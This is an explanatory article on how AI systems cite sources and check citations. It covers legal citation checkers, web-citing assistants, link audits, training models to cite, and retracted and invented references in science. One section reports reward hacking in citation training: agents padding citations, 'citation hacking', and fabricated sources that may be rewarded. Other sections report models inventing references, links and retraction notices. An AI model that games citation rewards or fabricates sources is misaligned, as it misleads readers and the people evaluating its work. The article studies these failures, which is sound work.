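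Sometimes a model filled a gap in the source with correct legal knowledge. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law but doesn't describe the offence. Most models accepted the claim, apparently because their training had covered that section. A lawyer might accept it too, since it is true. But a checker that relies on prior knowledge can't reliably tell whether a claim is in the source, and it will make mistakes when that knowledge is wrong or out of date.

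The models also had some trouble telling who was speaking. When the researchers attributed the majority's holding to a dissenting judge, or the reverse, the models caught the error 86% of the time on average. One of the wrong pages in Verma's test came from a dissent, and GPT-5 approved it. A dissent is not the law, so a checker has to do more than find the right words on the page. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should therefore check whether the source entitles the writer to make the claim. That depends on the source's court, date and status as well as its words.

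### One hundred citations, five wrong pages

A checker's false positive rate is the share of sound citations that it wrongly flags. This rate matters a great deal in a careful brief, where most citations are sound.

Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five of them give the wrong page. At Verma's rates for court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 catches 36.5% of the wrong pages and wrongly flags 4.1% of the correct citations, so it would catch about two of the five and flag about four of the other 95. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, catches 60.6% but wrongly flags 34.9%, so it would catch about three and flag about 33 correct ones.

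The table adds GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, a setting in which the model works through the problem at length before answering. It also shows the results of Verma's stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched.

| Model | Prompt | Wrong pages caught, of 5 | Sound citations flagged, of 95 | Share of flags that are right |
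|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 1.8 | 3.9 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stricter | 2.6 | 4.8 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Standard | 3.0 | 12.4 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Stricter | 3.7 | 18.5 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 3.0 | 33.2 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | Stricter | 3.9 | 46.8 | 8% |

A lawyer using GPT-4o with the standard prompt would open about 36 pages to find three errors, and two would remain. With Opus 4.6, the lawyer would open about six pages, and three errors would remain. The lawyer would still have to do the reading with either model. Opus is more useful as a quick first pass, because people soon start to ignore a checker that is wrong eleven times out of twelve, as GPT-4o is here.

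Catching more errors usually meant more false alarms, but the number of extra false alarms per additional error caught varied. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught as many wrong pages as GPT-4o with fewer than half the false alarms, so there is no good reason to choose GPT-4o. Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made models more sceptical of everything rather than more selective. That describes GPT-4o well, but the stricter prompt was worthwhile for Opus 4.6, which caught almost one more error for each additional false alarm.

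The last column depends on the share of citations that are wrong. If that share is e, recall is R and the false positive rate is F, then the share of flags that are right is eR / (eR + (1 − e)F). When e is small enough, even a low F produces more false alarms than correct flags.

The same adjustment applies to Liu and colleagues' benchmark, in which about a quarter of the citations were faulty. If only 5% were faulty and the tools wrongly flagged the same share of sound citations, Claude Code's precision would fall from 76% to about a third, and GPT-5's from 41% to about a tenth. A firm choosing a checker should test it on the firm's own briefs, with about as many errors as the firm expects to find.

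Newer models have already replaced the leading ones in both studies. The best-known models Verma tested were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by November Akarajaradwong and colleagues were testing Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Opus 4.8 are also out of date. The newer models are probably better checkers, but the improvement may be uneven. In Verma's test of court opinions, Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company, and GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer than GPT-5.

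### When none of the answers is right

Abstention means declining to answer when nothing suitable has turned up. Generative models, which write their answers as text, were poor at it in Demir's multiple-choice test, mentioned earlier. When none of the holdings offered was right, they still chose one 38% to 86% of the time.

In one question, a passage about whether a court should introduce a fairer remedy in hindsight cited *In re Bernal*. All five holdings offered mentioned remedies, but none was the holding the court had cited *Bernal* for. All six generative models picked the same wrong holding. The matching topic seems to have misled them here too.

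A cautious model will also abstain on some questions when the correct holding is available. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on only 4.2% of the questions that had a correct holding, but it picked a wrong holding on 37.8% of the questions that had none. Jev, the most cautious model in the study, abstained on 26.2% of the questions that had a correct holding and picked a wrong one on 30.1% of those that had none. A lawyer using Jev would often have to search for an authority that was already available to the tool.

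Jev is a decision model, a new kind of model that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. These probabilities let the user choose how cautious the tool should be. Suppose a wrong citation is k times as bad as an unnecessary lookup. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected loss of (1 − p)k, and abstaining has a loss of 1. The model should answer only if p is greater than 1 − 1/k. For k = 5, p must be above 80%, and for k = 10, above 90%.

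The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. In a pilot test, Demir asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence along with its answer. When there was no correct holding and the model picked one anyway, its average confidence was 91%, which would meet the rule's threshold even for k = 10.

A second model can reduce wrong citations. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, and the extra cost was about 1%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. By these figures, the second check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review.

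Using one model to check another works because models tend to make different mistakes. In the New York test, at least three of the seven models got each of 290 claims wrong, but all seven got only eight claims wrong. Two models that had learned to make the same mistakes would be much less useful for checking each other.

The models Demir tested were available in October 2026, so they are newer than those in the other two studies, but most were small, cheap versions running with little or no reasoning. The companies' best models might abstain more sensibly. The test also removed the right answer from 31% of the questions, and in real legal research the right answer could be missing much more or less often.

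Nobody has measured k for legal research, and it surely differs between a first draft and a brief about to be filed. At k = 10, the best policy for most of Demir's model pairs cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, but it sent more than half of the questions to a person.

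## AI answers that cite the open web

Legal research tools search a library that a publisher has selected and indexed. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cite whatever their searches find on the web, including news stories, forum posts and company pages. In one audit of systems from 2025, between 3% and 13% of the links had probably never existed. Other studies found that many working links led to pages that didn't support the answer.

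### Three ways to arrive at a citation

An assistant can write a reference from memory, predicting an author, a title and a year just as ChatGPT predicted the parts of *Varghese*. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of computer science papers and searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Half of the roughly 332,000 references matched no real paper. The best model, from DeepSeek, got 14% wrong, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 95% for the worst, Tencent's Hunyuan. The models also did much worse on recent work, inventing about 28% of the papers they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025.

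These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because each prompt required 10, 20 or 30 references and a model had to keep listing them after it ran out of papers it could recall. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Switching on web search made no consistent difference, perhaps because a model with a search tool can still answer without relying on it.

An assistant can also search first and answer from the pages it finds, adding citations as it writes. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the legal products use it too. A link that the software copies from the search results should lead to a page that existed when the search engine indexed it, but if the model types out the address itself, it can invent one.

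The third way is to write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) gives the example of RARR, a program that takes any model's finished answer, searches for evidence, and edits the parts the evidence doesn't support.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards, mostly using one small model from Meta. Human reviewers judged that 78% of answers with citations added afterwards were properly supported, compared with 69% of answers with citations added during writing. They found citations that were fabricated or from outside the expected sources in 37% and 41% of these answers, respectively. Retrieval mattered much more than timing. On a fact-checking dataset, it raised the citation score from 27% to 77% for the model that cited while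 writing.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the sentence they follow. (Both measure the answer itself, unlike the recall and precision in the previous section, which measured how well a checker finds errors.) Definitions vary between studies. Saxena and colleagues define recall as the share of a fixed list of correct sources that the answer cites.

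Suppose someone asks a chatbot how courts number their judgments, and the chatbot answers in four sentences based on three web pages. Page A is a history of neutral citation in England, page B is about Canadian courts, and page C is a short library guide that gives only the year the English scheme started.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. English courts began to number their judgments in 2001. | A, C | Both do |
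| 2. The scheme first covered the Court of Appeal and the Administrative Court. | A, B | Only A does |
| 3. It reached the rest of the High Court in London in 2002. | None | A would, but the answer doesn't cite it here |
| 4. Canadian courts get their numbers from England. | B | No, B contradicts it |

The cited pages support sentences 1 and 2, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 60%.

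It is easy to raise precision or recall if you let the other fall. If the chatbot kept only its first citation, precision would be 100% and recall 25%. If it cited all three pages after every sentence, recall would rise to 75%, because page A supports the first three sentences. But only four of the 12 citations would be useful, so precision would fall to 33%.

Neither number measures whether the sentences are true. Sentence 3 is correct but lowers recall because it has no citation. A false sentence would count as supported if the page it cited contained the same mistake.

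Early results on both measures were poor. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites two from 2023. In ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, even the best models lacked complete support half the time. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited AI search engines and found full support for 51.5% of sentences. Newer systems have long since replaced those tested in both studies.

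### Training models to cite

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text browser and saved quotations as it went. People first showed it how to do the task, then compared pairs of its answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also learned from human ratings, and it had to back each answer with a quotation. As it wrote the quotation, the software limited it to words that continued a passage in the source. That prevents invented quotations like those in *Farris*, but the model can still pick a real quotation that doesn't support its answer.

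Human ratings are slow and expensive, so recent projects often use a language model as the judge. These projects use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents this way on puzzle questions whose answers depend on first identifying several unnamed people, places or things.

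Their software splits each question into separate facts before training. When the agent answers, a judge model checks whether the answer names everything that a fact refers to, and whether the pages it cites support the fact. The software then checks that each supported fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts. The citation score is the share of facts that pass all of these checks. The full reward for a correct answer is

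0.7 + 0.3 × (its citation score ÷ the best citation score among the attempts at that question)

and a wrong answer gets nothing. If six facts out of ten pass in a correct answer and eight pass in the best attempt, the first answer's reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.925.

Zhang and colleagues added several of these rules to stop agents from gaming the reward. An agent could raise its score by citing a huge number of pages, so one rule limits the judge to 20 of them. Without the connection check, agents learned to find things that matched individual facts but were unrelated to the answer. When wrong answers could also earn citation points, a small model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%.

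With all the rules in place, the larger model answered 24.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 18.9% when training rewarded only correct answers. Its citations also improved, though on a sample of questions only about half the facts passed every check. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the 164 verdicts on support that they checked, but those verdicts were on answers from before reinforcement learning. The judge could be less accurate on answers from a model trained for weeks to produce answers it accepts.

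*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses the term "citation hacking" for citing every retrieved document, and subtracts points for irrelevant citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tells its grader to rate a statement "fully supported" if the source supports most of it. A model trained on that reward could add a small invented detail to a well-sourced sentence without losing points, and in a legal brief that detail might decide the case.

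*ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids a judge model by taking passages from published papers, removing the citation, and asking the model to find the cited paper. The model searches an index of papers and must choose one it has retrieved. It scores 1 if that is the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. The model can't invent a paper or cite twenty at once, but it gets no credit for finding a better source than the author did.

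Training can also encourage models to invent sources if nobody checks whether the sources exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested this with 900 questions and 12 open models at different stages of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while getting worse at what it is supposed to measure. Among models trained to follow instructions and please raters, 34% of answers to a plain question contained a fabricated or misused source, compared with 74% when the prompt asked for at least two academic citations. In base models, which have learned only to predict text, the rate fell from 9% to 1% with the same request, but these models rarely cite anything.

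Some of that rise comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as bad if any of its citations was bad. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being bad, an answer with one citation has a 40% chance of counting as bad, and an answer with two has a 64% chance. A control prompt that asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources produced far fewer bad answers, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. But those answers also had fewer citations, so the control doesn't remove the effect of citation count.

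A simple scoring program that saw only the surface features of citations preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A reward based only on those features would therefore favour invented sources. The study describes the claim that such a reward caused the fabrication as "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been doing what the prompt asked. Settling the question would require training the same model with different rewards.

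When another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. The High Court doubted that such an instruction would materially reduce the risk of false citations, and a lawyer would still have to check whatever the models cited.

### Where the answer really came from

A cited source can support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful. Adding sources after the answer is finished cannot produce a faithful citation,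 because the answer existed before the search.

Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model that cites retrieved pages. They took short phrases the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them without context into other documents, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when they had chosen the document at random, and 57% of the time when it was one the model had considered relevant but had not cited. This is good evidence that the model often matched words instead of using the page's content. Wallat and colleagues overstate the result when they say that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, because the 57% comes from documents with planted phrases, which ordinary pages don't contain.

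Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved pages, and asked the question again. For example, if the pages now give 1912 for a bridge that opened in 1937, a model that still answers 1937 has used its memory instead of the pages. Six small open models answered from memory between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time. The four larger ones cited a page for 89% to 100% of those answers, even though the page now gave a different date.

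Standard software for checking support couldn't distinguish answers from memory from the other answers. Abbas and colleagues argue that no support checker can, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in normal use, but it doesn't explain the failure in their experiment, where the cited pages no longer agreed with the answers from memory. The checker they used was bad at noticing dates. For one model, the cited page contained the answer's date for none of the 35 answers from memory and for 96.5% of the others, so a simple text search would have done very well.

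The test also counts some sensible behaviour as a fault. One model relied on memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. A model may be right to ignore an absurd date, as long as it doesn't cite the page for the real one. The largest Qwen model often did better by reporting the date on the page, giving the one it remembered, and saying that the source looked wrong.

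Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants from the citation. A lawyer may know a rule by heart and look up a case for it afterwards, and no judge would object if the case supports the rule. Someone who only wants to verify a claim can likewise ignore how the model reached it, so Saxena and colleagues can reasonably recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes uses, even though such citations are never faithful.

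An unfaithful citation, one the model did not rely on for its answer, is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that has already decided on an answer may ignore nine pages that contradict it and cite the one that agrees. It may also keep giving that answer after the facts change. *ProvenAI* (2026) tests a source's influence by removing it and checking whether the answer or its citations change. This test can miss a source the model used, because removing one of two pages that contain the same fact changes nothing.

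### Links to pages that never existed

In the largest audit of links, Rao and colleagues checked about 53,000 links from ten systems that had answered research questions in English and Chinese. They looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and called it stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't. The table shows five of the ten systems, including two deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

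| System | Links | Dead | Dead with no archived copy | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Gemini's agent gave an average of 113 links per report, about 15 of which showed no sign of ever having existed. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that it generated some addresses instead of copying them from search results. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were to real pages that had since disappeared.

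Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent links more often than ordinary search models (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But they tested only two agents, and nearly three-quarters of those links came from Gemini's agent. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models, so the difference looks like a fault in one product rather than a general weakness of long reports.

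They also describe their rates as lower bounds, although gaps in the archive push the rates up. A real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated once it goes offline. If the archive had missed a fifth of the real pages that OpenAI's agent cited and that later went offline, the agent's true hallucination rate would be about 1.9% instead of 3.5%. No archive of the web is complete, so checking a cited page against one has the same problem as searching for a judgment in an incomplete database.

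To fix this, they wrote a link checker in 83 lines of Python and let three newer models use it while answering. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true improvement is slightly smaller, because between 10% and 20% of the links were classed as "unknown", mostly because websites block automated visitors, and 11% of a sample of these were dead. Counting them would add one or two percentage points to the final rates.

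GPT-5 nano, a very small model, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds. The checker tests only whether a page exists, so a model could satisfy it by replacing a dead link with any live page, even an irrelevant one. The experiment didn't measure whether the replacements supported the answers.

### Links that work but don't support the answer

AI-generated medical answers can include working links to pages that don't support their claims. Kevin Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup (2025), which uses a language model to split medical answers into separate statements and compare each one with the pages it cites. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, the models they tested without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4o with web search gave valid links far more often, but its sources still failed to support about 30%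 of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading citation, in 31%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences and may have graded strictly, but that wouldn't explain why Gemini did so much worse than the others.

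Both studies tested products that are now more than a year old. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about where errors arise in deep-research agents. It examined the three highest-ranked open-source systems. In each, searcher agents summarise web pages, researcher agents turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

Most of the steps that handled one document at a time were very accurate. One system's searcher summarised single pages and made mistakes in 0.9% of its sentences, while another's summarised all the results of a search together and made mistakes in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the top-ranked system, 85% of the errors in the final reports arose when the orchestrator put everything together. About a third of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material didn't support. The rest were problems with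 citations, such as dropping one that a sentence needed.

Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original snippets from web pages in place of the researchers' notes. Citation recall rose by 5%. The gain is modest, the study covered just 20 research tasks, and the automatic grader matched human verdicts on only 76% of the sentences compared. Still, their explanation makes sense. Each time an agent rewrites a passage, the link between the claim and its source can break, so it helps to keep the original words attached for as long as possible.

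An AI answer can get a perfect score for citation support even if its sources are unreliable. For example, a report could cite a company's press release accurately in every sentence and still mislead its readers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks a claim, its citation, the supporting passage and the source's reliability together.

### Pages that change after someone cites them

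A court issues a judgment once, gives it a number, and numbers its paragraphs. Anyone can publish a web page, and its address only shows where to find it today. The owner can rewrite the page without leaving a trace. Most pages have no numbered paragraphs, so there is no standard way to cite a specific passage, and no citator records that a later article has shown the page to be wrong.

Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center estimate that a quarter of the web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 had disappeared. Changed pages are a harder problem because the link still works. If a chatbot accurately reports a page in March and the owner edits it in April, a reader in May will think the chatbot made a mistake. If the page was wrong in March, a later correction may make the citation look better than it was.

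Lawyers ran into this problem when they began to cite web pages. In 2014 Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig checked links in the *Harvard Law Review*, other Harvard law journals and US Supreme Court opinions. More than 70% of the links in the journals, and half of those in the opinions, no longer led to the material originally cited. Rao and colleagues, in their paper about unreliable citations, repeat the first figure as the share of links that "no longer resolve". The original study doesn't quite support that claim, because its count included live pages whose content had changed.

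The remedy was Perma.cc, a service that the Harvard Law School Library runs with other libraries. When an author submits the address of a page, Perma.cc saves a copy and creates a permanent link to that copy, which the author prints beside the original link. If the page later changes or disappears, readers can still open the copy.

Perma.cc solves the problem that affects readers most, but only if someone saves the page while it still contains the cited material. The copy shows only what the page contained that day. Saving a page doesn't make it reliable, and readers can't tell from the copy whether the owner has since corrected the original.

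An AI assistant is better placed than a law journal here because it has to download a page's text before answering from it. If it saved that text with the date, a reader could compare the answer with exactly what the model received, and an auditor could tell whether a citation was wrong from the start or the page changed afterwards. Copyright and storage costs are probably bigger obstacles than the technology.

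### Showing the passage, and whether anyone reads it

Some products now return the supporting passage along with the link. Anthropic's Citations feature, released in January 2025, splits the documents a developer supplies into sentences. The model cites the sentences it relies on, and the software copies their text into the answer, so the quotation always matches the document. Web browsers can also open a page at a particular phrase and highlight it, if the link includes the phrase. Both features help readers find the cited passage, much as paragraph numbers do, without requiring anyone to number the paragraphs.

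Showing the passage makes checking much faster. In the earlier formula for when a lawyer will check a citation, c, the time needed to check, might fall from ten minutes of searching a long page to a few seconds of reading. But the passage may still not support the claim. The model may quote an irrelevant sentence, or leave out the next sentence when it contradicts the claim.

Easier checking matters because few people follow the links. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its search results, people clicked on a source in the summary in only 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Many of those searches were surely about trivial things, so people may check more often when the answer matters, but we can't tell from these figures.

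Researchers aren't much more careful, even though citing sources is part of their job. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 of them, recruited mostly through social media and emails to authors and reviewers at computer science conferences. Of these, 87% used AI tools in their work, and 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made references without checking them. Among those who reviewed papers, 77% said they didn't check the references thoroughly. People tend to understate bad habits in surveys, so the true figures may be higher.

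Asking another chatbot to check the references doesn't solve the problem either, at least with the 13 models that Xu and colleagues tested. They gave each model 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were which, with web search switched on. The average score was 38%, when guessing would have scored about 50%. A result that far below chance suggests that the references were unusually deceptive, with real ones that were hard to find and false ones that looked familiar. Newer models should do better, but it is still safer to search a database and have a person check any reference it can't match.

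## Scientific citation indexes and retraction notices

Scientists build on earlier papers much as judges build on earlier cases, and in 1955 a former Shepard's executive helped adapt the legal citator for science. The Science Citation Index that followed lists the later papers that cite an earlier one, but doesn't show whether they support or reject it. Journals retract bad papers, which is the closest thing science has to overruling a case, but researchers and language models often keep using them. Since 2024, a growing number of papers have also cited sources that never existed.

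### From Shepard's to the Science Citation Index

William Adair had been executive vice president of the company that published Shepard's. Doctors and engineers occasionally asked the company whether a citator might work in their fields, but nobody there had time to find out. Eugene Garfield recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that Adair wrote to a medical indexing project in about 1953. Garfield was working on the project and had never heard of Shepard's.

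At Garfield's suggestion, Adair explained the legal citation system to scientists in *Citation Indexes for Scientific Literature* (1955). He mainly argued that a subject index reflects its compiler's opinion of where a topic belongs, whereas a citation index connects works based on what their authors cite. One obstacle he saw was that scientific articles had no standard reference like the permanent volume and page number of a court case.

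In *Citation Indexes for Science*, Garfield (1955) proposed giving every journal and every article a number. For example, he numbered Hans Selye's paper on how the body responds to stress 11123a-687, where 11123a identifies the journal and 687 the article. The DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for each article, now serves the same purpose.

Garfield hoped his index would "eliminate the uncritical citation of fraudulent, incomplete, or obsolete data" by leading scholars to a paper's critics. To test this, he went through five years of one journal, more than 500 articles, and found 23 that cited Selye's paper on adaptation. The standard medical index listed none of them under "Adaptation". But many of the 23 cited the paper only in general terms, without an exact page, and several listed it in their references but never mentioned it in the text.

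Garfield's sample entry had code letters, as Shepard's did, but they recorded the type of citing document: R for a review, A for an abstract and O for an original article. They didn't record how the document treated Selye, so a scholar looking for criticism would have to open all 23 documents. Frank Shepard's first gummed slips had the same limitation. Garfield probably left this information out because of cost. He estimated that science produced 50 to 100 times as much material as Shepard's covered, and he expected relatively unskilled staff to do most of the coding, whereas deciding whether one paper refuted another would have required scientists.

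Garfield's company began publishing the Science Citation Index in the 1960s. According to *Citation Indexes*, an article by one of its staff, the 1969 edition filled 11 volumes with 4 million citations from about 341,000 items. Garfield had also suggested measuring a paper's influence, which he called its "impact factor", by counting its citations. A paper that refutes Selye's theory adds as much to his count as one that confirms it.

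### Restoring the labels by machine

A commercial index called scite tries to restore the treatment labels. It extracts the sentences around each citation and uses a machine learning model to classify the citation as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the earlier paper.

In 2023, three librarians, Caitlin Bakker, Nicole Theis-Mahon and Sarah Jane Brown, tested software that labels citations as supporting, mentioning or contrasting. They used 98 citations of retracted publications in systematic reviews, which are papers that pool the evidence on a question. The librarians judged 42 supporting, 39 mentioning and 17 contrasting. The software labelled two supporting and the other 96 mentioning, so it missed all 17 contrasting citations. It agreed with the librarians on at most 41 citations, while a program that labelled every citation "mentioning" would have agreed on 39.

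The sample was small and probably difficult. A review can include a study's numbers in its calculations without endorsing them in any sentence. A person who reads the whole review will notice this, but a program given only a few sentences won't. Newer models would probably do better, but the language models Demir and Canbaz tested on court decisions were also weakest on rare labels.

### How a retraction reaches a reader

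A retraction usually starts with a complaint to a journal. If the editors agree that readers can't rely on the paper, the journal publishes a notice that names the paper and explains the decision. The paper normally stays online with "RETRACTED" added to its title. The publisher should also report the notice to Crossref, the non-profit where most journals register their DOIs, so that software can link the notice to the paper.

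Publishers don't always mark retracted papers clearly, so Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, built its own database. Crossref bought the database in 2023 and made it free. Reference managers such as Zotero use it to warn people who have a retracted paper in their library, but a copy downloaded before the retraction carries no warning itself.

Retraction can be slow. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary on the aging brain in September 2025 and retracted it nine months later. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"), report that the authors had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in the main medical database, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. Nobody could find the works cited in most of the published article's dozen or more references. The identifiers were correct,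 and an ordinary lookup would have converted them without error.

Many papers that need a notice never get one. In November 2025 a pharmaceutical journal published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article and credited it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the reference was still there. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a large audit of medical papers, told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged for invented references remained uncorrected.

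Even a published notice has a limited effect. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the passages were presumably written before the notice appeared, but that doesn't explain citations made more than a year or two later. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) discusses a paper on soy labels and taste by the food researcher Brian Wansink, which its journal retracted in April 2017. Of the Wansink paper's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction.

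### What language models do with retracted papers

McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended Wansink's paper as the most directly relevant study, described it as peer-reviewed, and didn't mention that it had been retracted.

That was one question, but larger tests found the same problem. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. None of its 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. That year, MIT Technology Review asked four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources and cited five in a repeat test.

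In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models running offline the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, early enough for the models to have learned of the retractions in training. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the papers as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 16%, and DeepSeek R1 12%.

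The models' explanations suggest that they mostly checked the supplied text for a warning. They often answered that the title and abstract did not indicate a retraction. Thelwall's comparison set, meant to contain sound papers, happened to include three retracted ones whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models got eight of the nine answers about these papers right. A label on the document therefore worked much better than the models' memory of retractions.

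Working from titles and abstracts, the models wrongly called a sound paper retracted only 28 times in nearly 49,000 answers, but these false claims could be very convincing. One model wrote a complete retraction notice with a made-up journal reference and detailed charges of plagiarism.

All these models are older than the current ones, and an assistant connected to the internet can look up a DOI in Crossref's free data. But the 2025 test of research tools shows that internet access isn't enough, because all those tools could search. Consensus improved when its developers added the retraction records.

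### Counting invented references

Topaz's audit in *The Lancet* (May 2026) covered 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025.

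*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a smaller check by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells a citation checker. The software ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. At least 65 cited something that did not seem to exist. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would have the same problem.

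Invented references have been a bigger problem at computer science conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that a leading machine learning conference rejected 647 submissions for 2026 because of invented references.

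| Papers checked | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Biomedical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |
| Publications from five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1 in 62 |
| Three language technology conferences, 2025 | 1 in 38 |
| Submissions to a machine learning conference for 2026 | 1 in 30 |

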